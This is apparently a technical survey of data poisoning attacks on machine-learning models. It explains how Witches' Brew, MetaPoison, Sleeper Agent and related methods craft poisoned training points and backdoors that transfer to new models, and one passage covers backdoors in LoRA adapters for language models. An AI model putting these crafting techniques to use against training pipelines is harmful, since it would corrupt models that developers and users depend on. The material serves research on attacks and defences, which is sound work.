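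The scattered results they plotted came from a simple label-flipping attack, which picks genuine images at random and gives them the wrong label. The scatter shows that training this network was unstable, which makes the outcome of any attack vary. It doesn't prove state overfitting, because nobody had fitted those images to any model state. In a more relevant comparison by Suya and colleagues, crafted points did more damage when the attacker knew the victim's starting weights than when the victim drew new ones, although even then they beat label flipping. The researchers trained on the whole dataset at once in this test, so batch order played no part.

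Some older attacks depend very heavily on one model state. *Feature collision* alters a training image until a network represents it with internal features similar to those of the target image. It assumes that the victim will start from a network the attacker already has and change it only slightly. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) criticised some poisoning papers for using one initialisation for all their experiments, or a single target image. It averaged results over 100 trials, each using one of ten trained networks drawn at random. Feature collision succeeded in 92 percent of trials in roughly its original setting, but in only 0 to 3 percent, depending on the architecture, in the paper's benchmark for networks trained from scratch. Training from scratch builds new features, which removes the similarity the attacker created. The benchmark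 also limits the changes to each image more tightly, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

Single runs can also be misleading for language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. In a first sweep with one random seed, the backdoor worked on 1.7 percent of test inputs with ten poisoned examples and on 100 percent with 25. That seed determined the choice of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the shuffling. The paper notes that such a sweep can't distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual one that varies a lot between seeds.

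A failed run may be just as misleading. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a method for selecting the poisoned examples that plant the strongest backdoor. In one setting, the backdoor had a success rate of zero when the victim trained on all the data in each step. With small random batches, the same data gave a success rate of 71 percent on the best seed, so moving to a new training path doesn't always hurt the attacker.

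### An attack crafted at a single state

In *Witches' Brew*, from the same year as MetaPoison, the attacker trains one clean surrogate, freezes it, and crafts every point at that state. The points still work on networks trained from new random parameters, with the data reshuffled every epoch. This shows that state overfitting can be avoided even when all the points are crafted at a single state.

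The attacker's ideal would be to have the model train on the chosen image with the wrong label. The feasible set rules that out, so the attacker looks for permitted images whose gradients imitate the gradient of that forbidden example. If the average gradient of the poisoned points equalled g_T at every state the victim visits, ordinary training would lower the target loss although the target never appears in the data. *Witches' Brew* considers this infeasible, because gradients vary so much in length between stages of training. The attacker therefore ignores length and maximises the gradient alignment

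cos φ = (g_T · g_P) / (|g_T| · |g_P|)

at the frozen state, with g_P now standing for the summed gradients of all the poisoned points.

Matching direction is enough because the sign of cos φ alone determines whether a sufficiently small step on the poisoned points raises or lowers the target loss. The gradients' lengths affect only the size of the change. If the poisoned gradients at some later state point the same way but are a tenth as long, each step changes the target loss by about a tenth as much, but it still helps the attacker, and there are thousands of steps. An attacker who also tried to match the length would use part of the limited pixel changes to reproduce a value that is right only at the crafting state.

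Small pushes can add up in this way even if no single step comes close to success. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the surrogates still classified the target correctly on average after two updates on the poisoned points, but victims trained on the same points from start to finish often misclassified it.

*Witches' Brew* also gives a condition under which the target loss must fall. Let g be the gradient of the whole training loss, on poisoned and genuine examples together, and let φ now be the angle between g and g_T. Let S be a bound on how fast g_T can change as the parameters move. A step lowers the target loss if

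η · S < cos φ · |g_T| / |g|

The proof starts from the linear estimate of the change and adds the worst-case effect of curvature. (The printed proposition swaps the two lengths, but its proof leads to the form above.) If the condition holds with some margin, and the alignment stays above a fixed positive number from some step onward, then g_T shrinks to zero. The model then settles where the target loss has no slope, which need not be where the loss is low.

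The proposition assumes that alignment persists but does not explain why it should. If alignment does not persist, the result is state overfitting. *Witches' Brew* acknowledges persistence as its strongest assumption, since the attacker maximises alignment at one state but needs it at every state the victim passes through.

The limiting case gives one reason to expect some persistence. If the attacker could change an image without restriction, the best poisoned image would be the target itself with the attacker's label, and its gradient would be perfectly aligned at every state. In the two-weight example, this would be the point (1, 0) with label 1, which pulls w₁ towards 1 from any state. The feasible set forces the attacker to use (a, a) instead, and the second coordinate makes the effect depend on w₂. A looser feasible set should therefore make points less dependent on the state, but this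 is only a tendency. *Witches' Brew* tested MetaPoison with a larger permitted pixel shift (32 instead of 16) and found that it did worse. The paper suggests that the cause was overfitting or settings unsuited to the larger shift.

They also measured alignment during training in one poisoned and one clean ResNet-18. The average alignment was positive in both models early on. It later turned negative in the clean model, where normal training increased the target loss, but stayed positive in the poisoned model. Each average covers a whole epoch, including batches with few or no poisoned images.

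### What the ablations changed

For the main tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers drew ten random combinations of target and poisoned images, crafted one poisoned set for each, and trained eight newly initialised victims on every set. The poisoning rate was 1 percent and the largest pixel shift was 16. Victim training used *data augmentation*, which randomly crops and flips each image every time it is used. In the standard method, the attacker also applies random crops and flips while crafting. The table shows the results of removing or changing one part of the standard method.

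| Crafting method | Average success | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: one surrogate, augmentation, 250 steps | 91.25% | 6.14 |
| Squared distance between gradients instead of alignment | 61.25% | 9.75 |
| 50 steps instead of 250 | 40.00% | 10.87 |
| No augmentation during crafting | 32.50% | 12.27 |

The result for squared distance supports the case for ignoring length, although squared distance did better in very narrow networks.

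In a further test, neither the attacker nor the victim augmented the images, and the attack succeeded every time on victims with new random initializations. The new initialization therefore did no harm by itself, and the fall to 32.5 percent came from the victim's cropping and flipping. The points crafted without augmentation depended heavily on their exact pixels. In an experiment that changed both the initialization and the augmentation, this weakness could easily be mistaken for overfitting to the model state. An ensemble of eight surrogates, without augmentation during crafting, reached 78.75 percent. *Witches' Brew* concludes that augmentation can replace such an ensemble with much less computation.

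The attacker also uses *restarts*, which repeat the search from several random alterations and keep the set with the best alignment at the frozen state. More restarts improved the attack even with a single surrogate, and larger ensembles gave a modest further gain. Both restarts and additional optimisation steps at the frozen state led to more success on victims the attacker had never seen. Severe state overfitting would have limited the improvement to the frozen state.

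A single surrogate was enough for *Witches' Brew* but not for Huang and colleagues. Their attack minimises the target loss two updates ahead, so it takes account of gradient lengths and of the genuine examples in those updates. *Witches' Brew* ignores both, and its frozen surrogate has already been trained. The results for squared distance suggest that gradient length explains part of the difference. The choice of what to match certainly matters, because when *Witches' Brew* matched final-layer features instead of gradients, with a single surrogate and the rest of the method unchanged, success on ResNet-18 fell from 90 to 1.25 percent. How long the surrogate has trained also has some influence. With a pixel shift of 16, 20 epochs were enough to make it useful, but with a shift of 8 the attack kept improving as the surrogate trained for longer.

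A later retest gives a better idea of how reliable the method is. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They tested each of these 900 attacks on eight victim models, each trained from a new random start. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but results varied widely between attacks. In 58.67 percent of cases the attack worked on all eight victims, and in 17.44 percent it worked on fewer than 40 percent of them.

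In most of these cases, the victim's random start made no visible difference. It did in the cases with mixed results, where the same poisoned set worked on some victims and failed on others. A set that failed on all eight victims might have overfitted to the surrogate, or it might have been too weak to work on any model. Xu and colleagues found that success depends heavily on the target picture. They trained clean models from many random starts and recorded how often, across all epochs, each model classified a given picture correctly. Attacks on pictures that the models got wrong more often succeeded 93.83 percent of the time on average. For pictures that the models almost always got right, the success rate was as low as 47.28 percent in some classes.

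### Points made at a deliberately damaged state

*Witches' Brew* crafts its points at a healthy, trained state and targets one image. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried an availability attack that is harder to transfer, crafted at a state the victim would probably never reach. They exploited a weakness of ReLU units, which are common in neural networks and output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every example passes back no gradient and can stop learning.

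They first put a local copy of the network into a state meant to encourage such dead units, either by training it on genuine examples in a harmful order or by rearranging its weights. In that state, they computed a reference gradient for each digit class. They then created synthetic images using gradient inversion, which searches for inputs that produce a given gradient. As in *Witches' Brew*, they matched only the gradient's direction, not its length. They added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, shuffled everything, and trained a separately initialised network for five epochs.

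Clean training gave about 96 percent accuracy. With images made at the state reached through harmful ordering, the network ended at about 86 to 88 percent under nine of the ten digit labels, but stayed close to the clean result throughout under the label 9. With images made at the rearranged state, it ended near 87 percent under eight labels. Under the label 9 it recovered in the fourth epoch, and under the label 6 it rose from about 87 to about 94 or 95 percent in the fifth.

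This result appears to be an exception to state overfitting, but the evidence is limited. Poisoned points amounting to a third of one percent of the data, made at one artificial state, did lasting damage in a shuffled run from a different start. However, Li and colleagues ran each condition only once and claim no statistical significance. They also trained with a fixed random seed by default, so the conditions may have shared a starting state. If so, the nine similar results are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. The runs were also short, at five epochs, and some of the networks were recovering when training ended.

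Two details make the cause uncertain. When Li and colleagues added 200 images for every label, 2,000 in all, the network recovered fully under both methods. If each group of 200 did its own damage, ten groups should have done more than one. The size of the drop also suggests that the network may have stopped recognising a single digit. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a network that failed on one and read the others normally would score about 86 percent. A sudden return to 94 or 95 percent would fit the network recognising that digit again. Measuring accuracy for each digit would settle whether this happened, and counting dead units would show whether the intended mechanism was at work.

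The most useful missing comparison is with unusual images that weren't crafted as poison. Someone could add 200 pictures of clothing or random noise, all labelled as the same digit, and train from the same starts. If accuracy also fell to about 87 percent, the damage would come from a cluster of strange inputs with one label, and the carefully damaged state would have contributed nothing. Because these images aren't fitted to any state, their success also wouldn't be evidence for or against state overfitting.

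If the odd images did no harm, something more specific in the inverted images would have to be causing the damage. The next control would be to invert images at an ordinary trained state. If those did as much damage as the images inverted at the damaged state, the cause would be gradient inversion rather than the dead units. The experiment would show that an effect crafted at the damaged state had carried over to another state only if the images from the damaged state did clearly more damage than both controls over many random starts.

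## Crafting points for many model states and random subsets

An attacker who can't know which state the victim's model will be in can try each poisoned point at many plausible states and keep the version with the best average effect. Write R(θ) for the attacker's loss, a number that is low when the attack has worked. In a targeted attack, R is the loss on the chosen input with the attacker's label. The averaged problem is then:

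minimise E[ R(U(θ; P, B)) ] over all P in F

U stands for the model state after a short stretch of training that starts at θ and uses the poisoned points P together with genuine examples B. As in the first section's version of the problem, the average E runs over random starting parameters and batch orders. Here it also covers stages of training and the random choice of B. The attacker estimates it by drawing M states and batches and minimising the average over those:

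(1/M) · Σ R(U(θₘ; P, Bₘ))

With independent draws, the gradient of this sum is correct on average, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so at M = 24 the error is about a fifth of the error with a single draw.

Crafting poisoned images against many model states guards against overfitting in the same way as training a model on more examples. The pixels of the poisoned images correspond to the parameters, the model states to the training examples, and newly trained victim models to the test set. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million adjustable pixel values, enough to fit the peculiarities of one network.

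In the two-weight example from the previous section, the poisoned point (a, a) raises the target output by η·a at weights (0, 0) and by η·a·(1 − a) at weights (0, 1). The table compares three ways of choosing a to show the effect of averaging.

| The attacker maximises | a | Effect at (0, 0) | Effect at (0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect at (0, 0) | 2 | +2η | −2η | 0 |
| The average effect | 1 | +η | 0 | +η/2 |
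| The smaller of the two effects | ½ | +η/2 | +η/4 | +3η/8 |

Averaging removes the reversal, but the point now has no effect at (0, 1). An attack can do well on average and still fail at some states, which is a reason to consider the worst state as well.

### MetaPoison's moving ensemble

MetaPoison, the 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, estimates the average with 24 surrogate models. Before crafting begins, the attacker trains each of them on clean data for a different number of epochs, so that together they cover the first 24 epochs of training. The attacker then repeats the following steps 60 times:

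1. Copy every surrogate and train the copy for two steps on batches that mix genuine images with the current poisoned ones.
2. Record the attacker's loss on the target image at the copy's new state, and discard the copy.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one more epoch on clean data. If it has passed the last epoch, give it new random parameters and start it again from epoch 0.
4. Average the 24 losses, compute how the average depends on each pixel of the poisoned images, and change the pixels to lower it. Then return any image that has left the feasible set to the permitted range.

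Because of the staggering, each update fits every poisoned image to both early and late model states. Without it, the attacker would fit the images to epoch 1, then to epoch 2, and could lose the earlier fit.

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, this attack succeeded in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Each victim started from new random parameters and trained for 200 epochs, far longer than any surrogate. The states after epoch 24 may matter little because well-fitted examples have small gradients, and the victims in one test fitted their training data perfectly after about 50 epochs. All the surrogates used the same learning rate and batch size, and no data augmentation. When victims used random crops and flips, or a very different learning rate or batch size, success fell somewhat but not substantially.

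Success levelled off at about 24 surrogates, and restarting them with new random parameters added only nine percentage points. Since the surrogates are one epoch apart, about one of them restarts in every round, so a full run uses roughly 80 starting states instead of 24. The small gain makes sense if 24 starts already cover most of the variety that matters.

The attacker's loss on the surrogate models was a poor guide to the attack's success. In a test with a 10 percent poisoning rate, the average surrogate loss fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then stayed flat, but the poisoned images kept getting more effective on newly trained victims for up to 200 rounds. The attacker could have detected this improvement only by training victim models in full.

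### Why two look-ahead steps are enough

A longer look-ahead seems closer to the real problem, since the victim trains to the end. Earlier attacks used a much longer one. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) cut training short and then ran gradient descent in reverse, which avoids storing every state. Huang and colleagues say it used 60 to 200 steps for deep networks, and that other methods that follow a whole training run would need about 100,000 in Huang and colleagues' setting. They also report that the 2017 attack compromised simple models but did not work on deep ones.

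To see what extra steps add, follow one small push that a poisoned image gives the parameters. In a direction where the training loss has curvature λ, each later step multiplies the push by about 1 − ηλ. There are three cases:

- If ηλ is 0.5, the push halves at every step and is down to a thousandth of its size after ten. A long look-ahead then spends most of its effort on contributions that have vanished.
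- If the loss is flat in that direction, the push survives unchanged, and its size after two steps is the same as after 200.
- If ηλ is 2.5, the push changes sign and grows by half at every step. After 60 steps it is more than ten billion times its original size, and the computed gradient is useless.

Huang and colleagues justify a short look-ahead by citing a proof that, under mild conditions, its error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and an earlier observation that numerical errors build up with each step. They also regard a short look-ahead as a form of regularisation, because a gradient computed exactly through one long run can overfit to that run's starting point and batch order, and the victim's run will be different.

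In their ablation, looking ahead one step produced clearly weaker poison, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve steps did slightly better. This supports two steps as a sensible choice, but not the claim that looking further ahead causes overfitting, since the longest look-ahead tested worked best. However, every test used the ensemble, which may have prevented overfitting that would appear with a single surrogate.

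Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) revived long look-ahead in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They computed the exact effect of every training pixel on the finished model by differentiating through the entire training run. They saved only a few model states and recreated the rest by replaying parts of the run. With standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite, much as the third case above would suggest. They became useful after Engstrom and colleagues changed the routine, for example by widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving its normalisation layers ahead of the activation functions.

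Replaying a training run requires a fixed initialization and data order, so each gradient is exact only for that run. Engstrom and colleagues draw a new random initialization, reshuffle the data and take a fresh batch of validation images each time they update the poison, so their attack combines a full look-ahead with the averaged objective. This availability attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack they cite lowered it only to 91 percent. Their attacker knows the learner's training algorithm but fixes all the points in advance, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker needed the victim's parameters at every step. The Engstrom result is therefore good evidence that a one-shot attacker can do broad damage to a neural network without relying on a particular model state.

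### Drawing new companions and new test data

A one-shot attacker knows neither the model state nor which genuine examples will share a batch with a poisoned point. Genuine examples affect the outcome because they move the parameters, both in the same step as a poisoned point and in the steps between poisoned points. If the attacker always used the same genuine batch while crafting, the poisoned pixels could come to depend on it, for instance by cancelling the gradient of one particular image that the victim will almost never draw in the same batch.

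The remedy is to draw new random batches of genuine data for every update of the poison and measure the effect of the poisoned points when trained alongside them. MetaPoison does this in its look-ahead steps, working through the whole dataset in small batches. With 125 images per batch and a poisoning rate of 1 percent, a batch contains on average one or two poisoned images and more than 120 genuine ones, so the measured effect of a poisoned image includes only what persists through much unrelated training.

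Each poisoned point also shares its batch with a random subset of the others. Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisoned dog pictures together, kept 500 of them, and compared these with 500 crafted as a set of that size. Both groups used the same original photographs, and each comparison covered six repetitions with 300 victims per set. The 500 pictures from the larger set did better. They therefore did not depend on the full set being present, which is useful to an attacker who can't be sure every picture will enter the dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more adjustable pixels made the search easier. Another possible reason is that batches with a dozen poisoned pictures have a larger effect than batches with only one or two, so the attacker can more easily tell which changes help.

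An attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general also doesn't know what inputs people will later give the model. The attacker has to measure damage on a limited set of held-out examples, and the resulting poison can harm the model on those and on little else. Pang and colleagues address this overfitting with an optional step in the accumulative attack, where the attacker sees the current model state and doesn't need to sample states. At the start of each round, the attacker can *bootstrap* the validation batch by randomly drawing a new batch of the same size from it with replacement. Some examples then appear several times, and about 37 percent do not appear at all. This prevents the attack from relying on a few influential examples, but it cannot help if the held-out examples as a whole are unlike the inputs the model will later receive.

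Huang and colleagues also tried MetaPoison as an availability attack, averaging the attacker's loss over random batches of held-out images. The error rate rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that each image adds a constraint on the poison. If so, sampling held-out images solves the overfitting problem, but it is still difficult to harm many predictions with a few poison points.

### Sampling the noise of a private learner

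*Differential privacy* guarantees that changing one training example barely alters the probability of learning any particular model. Learners usually achieve it by adding noise. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) study an attacker who knows the dataset, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the learner will draw. The attacker minimises their own expected loss over the noise distribution.

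They show that the gradient for a single random draw is correct on average, under mild mathematical conditions. At each step, the attacker can therefore draw new noise, compute the model the learner would produce with it, and adjust the poisoned examples. They also test a simpler attack that sets the noise to zero and uses the resulting model as a surrogate.

A small experiment by Ma and colleagues shows why the difference can matter. The attacker could alter all 317 training points and wanted the learner, a logistic regression with two weights, to end up at (2.6, 0). Without noise, one reference dataset leads to exactly those weights, so an attacker who ignored the noise might submit it. With noise, its expected loss was 2.12. The data they crafted against sampled noise lead to slightly off-target weights of (2.21, 0.04) without noise, but their expected loss with noise was only 1.08, probably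 because noise moves the model less when it is trained on these data.

The benefit depends on where the noise enters. In this experiment the learner adds it to the training loss, where it interacts with the data. Other private learners train normally and add noise b to the finished weights θ̂. If the attacker wants the weights θ′ and b averages to zero, the expected loss is

E[ ½|θ̂ + b − θ′|² ] = ½|θ̂ − θ′|² + ½E[|b|²]

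The last term does not depend on the training data, so the same poisoned points are best with and without noise, and sampling the noise does not help. More generally, averaging over a source of randomness helps only if it changes which poisoned points work best.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the most effective of four attack variants was generally one that sampled the noise. All their learners were logistic or ridge regressions, which have a single best solution for each draw of the noise. A deep network that adds noise at every training step is a harder case because the noise also changes the path of training.

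### Retraining the surrogate on the current poison

The attacker should average over the states the victim will visit, but those states depend on the points the attacker is still crafting, because the victim trains on the poisoned data. MetaPoison advances its surrogates on clean data only. During the two look-ahead steps, it trains copies of them on a little poison, then discards those copies.

A victim that has already trained on the poisoned images for several epochs has begun to fit them, so their gradients are smaller and may point in different directions. The victim may also have moved part of the way towards the attacker's goal, which changes the gradient that the poison should match.

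*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by retraining the surrogate during crafting. The attack plants a backdoor without showing the trigger, a small coloured patch, anywhere in the training data. The poisoned images are slightly altered pictures with correct labels. As in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker alters them to align their gradient with a target gradient, which here comes from pictures of one class that carry the patch and have the attacker's label. Crafting takes 250 steps. In the main experiments, Souri and colleagues paused four times at equal intervals to retrain the surrogate on the dataset with the current poison, then continued crafting with the retrained surrogate.

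The table gives the share of patched images that newly initialised victims assigned to the attacker's class. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a 1 percent poisoning rate, and ResNet-18 networks for both surrogates and victims. The reported margins are 4 to 6 percentage points.

| Surrogates | No retraining | Four retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.49% | 85.27% |
| 2 | 64.70% | 87.40% |
| 4 | 74.81% | 88.45% |

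Retraining one surrogate raised the success rate more than adding three others. Once the attacker retrained, extra surrogates added only two or three percentage points, which is within the margin of error. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, retraining twice raised the success rate from 22 to 44 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent.

Souri and colleagues attribute the gain to removing overfitting to a model trained on clean data. That is plausible, but retraining also means the attacker crafts the images against five model states in turn instead of one. Some of the benefit may come from this variety rather than from the poison in the retraining data. The four surrogates without retraining also provided several states, all of them clean, and did about ten points worse than one retrained surrogate. This comparison is rough, and with these margins it is suggestive at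 best. Retraining the surrogate on clean data at the same intervals would be a better control.

Souri and colleagues also sampled the patch's position. Placing it at random instead of always in the same corner raised success from 19.25 to 33.95 percent, before they added retraining or any selection of images. They then poisoned the images with the longest gradients, because these have more influence when the learner averages them with those of genuine images. This choice alone raised success to the 63.49 percent in the table.

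Retraining the surrogate does not prepare the poison for an unknown architecture, and neither did adding ResNet-18 surrogates in *Witches' Brew*. Images that Souri and colleagues crafted on one retrained ResNet-18 succeeded only 29 percent of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 32 percent on VGG11. Images crafted on an ensemble of two MobileNet-V2 and two ResNet-34 models, without retraining, succeeded 46 percent of the time on VGG11 and 70 percent on ResNet-18.

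### The worst nearby state

Instead of averaging over many states, the attacker can craft against the least favourable state in a small region. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, take this approach. They would ideally optimise the poison against the worst model that still fits the poisoned training data well. Since nobody can search all such models, they look only at states within a distance ρ of one surrogate θ*:

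minimise max R(θ* + v), where the maximum runs over all shifts v with |v| ≤ ρ

For a small ρ, the loss rises fastest along its own gradient, so the worst shift is approximately

v = ρ · ∇R(θ*) / |∇R(θ*)|

The maximum is then about R(θ*) + ρ·|∇R(θ*)|. An attacker who minimises this sum seeks a loss that is both low and flat, so that small parameter changes do not undo the attack. The name comes from *sharpness*, the usual term for how quickly a loss rises around a state. Developers already use a similar procedure to train models that do well on new data.

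He et al. add this idea to existing attacks. In the version for targeted attacks and backdoors, the attacker computes the gradient of R at the surrogate, moves the parameters a distance of 0.05 in the direction that makes the attack worse, and computes the gradient again. The poisoned images then have to align with this second gradient. The rest of the attack stays the same.

The table shows success rates for targeted attacks at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. He and colleagues repeated each setting 50 times with randomly initialised ResNet-18 victims, and the standard errors are between 1.5 and 4 points. The middle column gives the results for the method from *Witches' Brew*.

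| Dataset and largest pixel shift | Gradient alignment alone | With the worst nearby state |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 62.1% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 11.3% | 31.6% |

Some of these gains are individually small enough to be chance, but success rose in all six settings, and again in all six at a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent. The same change raised the success of Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 from 90.9 to 98.1 percent at a pixel shift of 16, and from 31.5 to 49.3 percent at a shift of 8. Availability attacks improved too, though these poison a large part of the dataset. When every training image was poisoned, the sharpness-aware version of one such attack reduced the victim's accuracy to 10.9 percent, close to guessing, compared with 21.2 percent for the original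 attack. With half the images poisoned, the victim still reached 90 percent accuracy.

It is less clear why the method works on new victims. Two networks that start from different random parameters are normally much further apart than 0.05 after training, so the search almost certainly never comes near the victim's state. He and colleagues acknowledge that the local search is an approximation and rely on their experiments to show that the benefit carries over. Flatness around one surrogate may correlate with more general robustness, but the success rates alone don't establish that.

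The version for targeted attacks also covers only part of state overfitting. The previous section traced the change in a poisoned point's effect to two curvature terms, one for the target's gradient and one for the poisoned point's own gradient. He and colleagues recompute the target's gradient at the shifted state but still compute the poisoned gradient at the original one. This procedure would have missed the reversal in the two-weight example, which came entirely from the poisoned gradient. To meet the requirement in the third row of the table at the start of this section, the attacker must evaluate both gradients at both states. In their availability attacks, however, He and colleagues compute the changes to the poisoned images at the shifted state.

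They also compared their method with averaging over several architectures and random starts, using the same underlying attacks. Crafting against the worst nearby state had a higher success rate than averaging over small ensembles and about the same rate as larger ones, in much less computing time. MetaPoison, which averages over many states but uses a different objective, reached 42.5 percent in the first setting of the table, well below gradient alignment at a single state. As in the tests in *Witches' Brew*, the objective optimised at each state mattered a great deal.

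## Reusing earlier points and building a set that works in any order

The attacks in the previous section alter a fixed number of points until those points work at many model states. An attacker can also build the set gradually, choosing each new point to supply what the earlier ones lack. For some models, the learner can train on the finished set in any order and end in the same state.

### Four kinds of reuse

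Attackers and learners can both reuse poisoned points, and "reuse" can mean four different things. The total training loss helps distinguish them because it sums one term per training example.

| Kind of reuse | Number of poisoned points | Total training loss |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker keeps earlier points and adds new ones | Grows | Gains new terms |
| The attacker starts a new search from earlier points | Stays the same | New terms replace the old ones |
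| The attacker inserts copies of a point | Grows | One term counts several times |
| The learner passes over the data repeatedly | Stays the same | Does not change |

MetaPoison starts each round of its search from the previous round's images, and only the final version reaches the victim. Inserting 40 copies of a point raises the poisoning rate, but training for 40 epochs does not, because the learner also uses every genuine example 40 times. Copies and repeated passes are easy to confuse because both make the model train on a point more often.

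### Adding one point at a time

The attack by Suya and colleagues keeps everything it has made. It begins with a target model θ′, a state that already does what the attacker wants. They obtained such states by training on genuine data plus many mislabelled copies of genuine examples. The attacker then looks for a smaller poisoned set that leads to the same state:

1. Train a model on the genuine data and all the poisoned points so far. Call the result θₜ.
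2. Search the feasible set for the point on which the loss of θₜ exceeds the loss of θ′ by the most.
3. Add that point to the set and return to step 1. Stop when the largest difference is below a chosen value ε.

The attacker needs the genuine data and the training method, but runs the whole procedure privately and submits the finished set before the victim starts training. It is therefore a one-shot attacker, even though it reacts to changes in its own simulated model.

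To see how the points add up, suppose a learner estimates a single number by minimising half the squared distance to its examples, so its estimate is their average. The ten genuine examples are all 0. The attacker wants the estimate to be 1 and may add any numbers between 0 and 2. As long as the estimate is below 1, the loss difference is largest at 2, so the attacker adds a 2 in every round. After k rounds the estimate is 2k/(10 + k), which reaches 1 after ten rounds. If the attacker replaced the old point each round, the estimate would stay at 2/11, or about 0.18.

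Suya and colleagues proved that the procedure converges. Let θ_c be the model trained on genuine data alone. Within T rounds, the largest loss difference between the attacker's model and the target falls to at most

ε = (α(T) + L(θ′; D) − L(θ_c; D)) / (γ · T)

Here γ is a positive constant for a given target and task. The theorem requires a convex loss, with enough curvature in either the loss or the *regulariser*, a penalty that usually keeps the weights small. The target must also be a state that training on some dataset could produce.

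The term α(T) comes from the theory of repeated prediction, in which a player chooses a model each round and an opponent then reveals a loss function. Suya and colleagues let the opponent reveal the loss on all the genuine data first, and the loss on one new poisoned point in each later round. The player always chooses the model with the lowest total loss so far, a strategy called *follow the leader*. The attacker gets this model in step 1. The player's *regret*, α(T), is its total extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight. Under the theorem's conditions, regret grows only as fast as log T.

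Since θ′ can do no better than the best single model, the player's total excess loss over θ′ is also at most α(T). The attacker picks every point to make that excess as large as possible. If the sum of T such excesses grows only logarithmically, their average shrinks towards zero, and at least one round has an excess no larger than the average. The guarantee therefore applies to the best round, which may not be the last. The attacker measures the difference in every round, so it can keep the best set. The proof also contains a regularisation term that the printed theorem omits, but this term does not grow with T, so convergence still holds.

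The argument depends on keeping the earlier points because the player minimizes the total loss so far. If the attacker dropped them, step 1 would no longer produce the leader, and the regret bound would not apply.

A second theorem gives the minimum number of poisoned points for any attack. Without regularisation, it says that for every rival model θ that does worse than θ′ on some permitted point,

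number of poisoned points ≥ (L(θ′; D) − L(θ; D)) / max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ′; x, y)]

The numerator is the rival's advantage on the genuine data. The poisoned points must make up for that advantage, and each can contribute at most the amount in the denominator. A point the attacker has discarded contributes nothing. In the averaging example, taking θ = 0 as the rival gives 5/1.5, so the attacker needs at least four points. Taking the model after nine poisoned points as the rival gives a bound of about 9.5, which proves that ten is the minimum. Suya and colleagues also use their attack's intermediate models as rivals to find a high lower bound.

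They tested this with support vector machines. On census data, the attacker wanted the model to classify all low-income members of a chosen group as high earners. Depending on the group, this took between 1,866 and about 2,163 poisoned points on top of 15,682 genuine ones, and the lower bounds on the number needed were only 11 to 14 percent below these figures. For attacks on overall accuracy, using images of digits or of dogs and fish, the lower bounds were between 21 and 53 percent below the number of points used, so better attacks of this kind may exist.

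The choice of target also matters, because the theorem implies that a target with a lower loss on genuine data should take fewer points to reach. For a classifier of 1s and 7s with an error rate of about 15 percent, Suya and colleagues found a second target with a lower loss. Reaching it took 3,206 points instead of 6,762, though 3,206 is still a quarter of the number of genuine images.

### Why the order drops out

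The total loss is a sum, so the order of its terms makes no difference. If the loss is strictly convex, it has at most one minimum, and full training ends there however the data is shuffled. In the averaging example, the attacker chose the tenth point for a model at 0.95, but a learner that used this point first would still finish at 1.

This does not make every poisoned point effective. The two-weight example also had a single minimum, and there the point crafted at (0, 0) moved the target output the wrong way in every order. That attacker had checked only the effect of one step, whereas Suya and colleagues' attacker checks the result of full training after every addition. The learner must also keep all the poisoned points for the set to have its full effect. If the learner in the averaging example discarded five of the ten, the estimate would fall from 1 to 0.67.

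The argument fails at step 1 for deep networks because their loss has many minima. The genuine data and the points so far no longer determine a single θₜ, so the model the attacker obtains need not be the leader, and the victim may end up with a different model. Stopping early causes a similar problem even with a convex loss, because the final state still depends on the starting weights and the most recent batches.

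Suya and colleagues tested their procedure on a small neural network that distinguishes 1s from 7s. The network was very sensitive to random seeds, and the procedure did not converge when they drew new starting weights each round, so they reused the same ones. Even then, adding about half as many poisoned points as genuine ones lowered accuracy on the 1s by less than 2 percent.

However, the measured loss difference had dropped sharply, and they suspected a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal. The search in step 2 may also have failed to find the maximum difference. That maximum cannot have been near zero, because a network that still classifies 1s correctly has a high loss on a 1 labelled as a 7, while the target model should have a low one. Consistent with a failed search, the attack worked once they limited the search to a fixed set of real images with wrong labels, where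 the attacker can check every candidate. Convolutional networks still gave erratic results.

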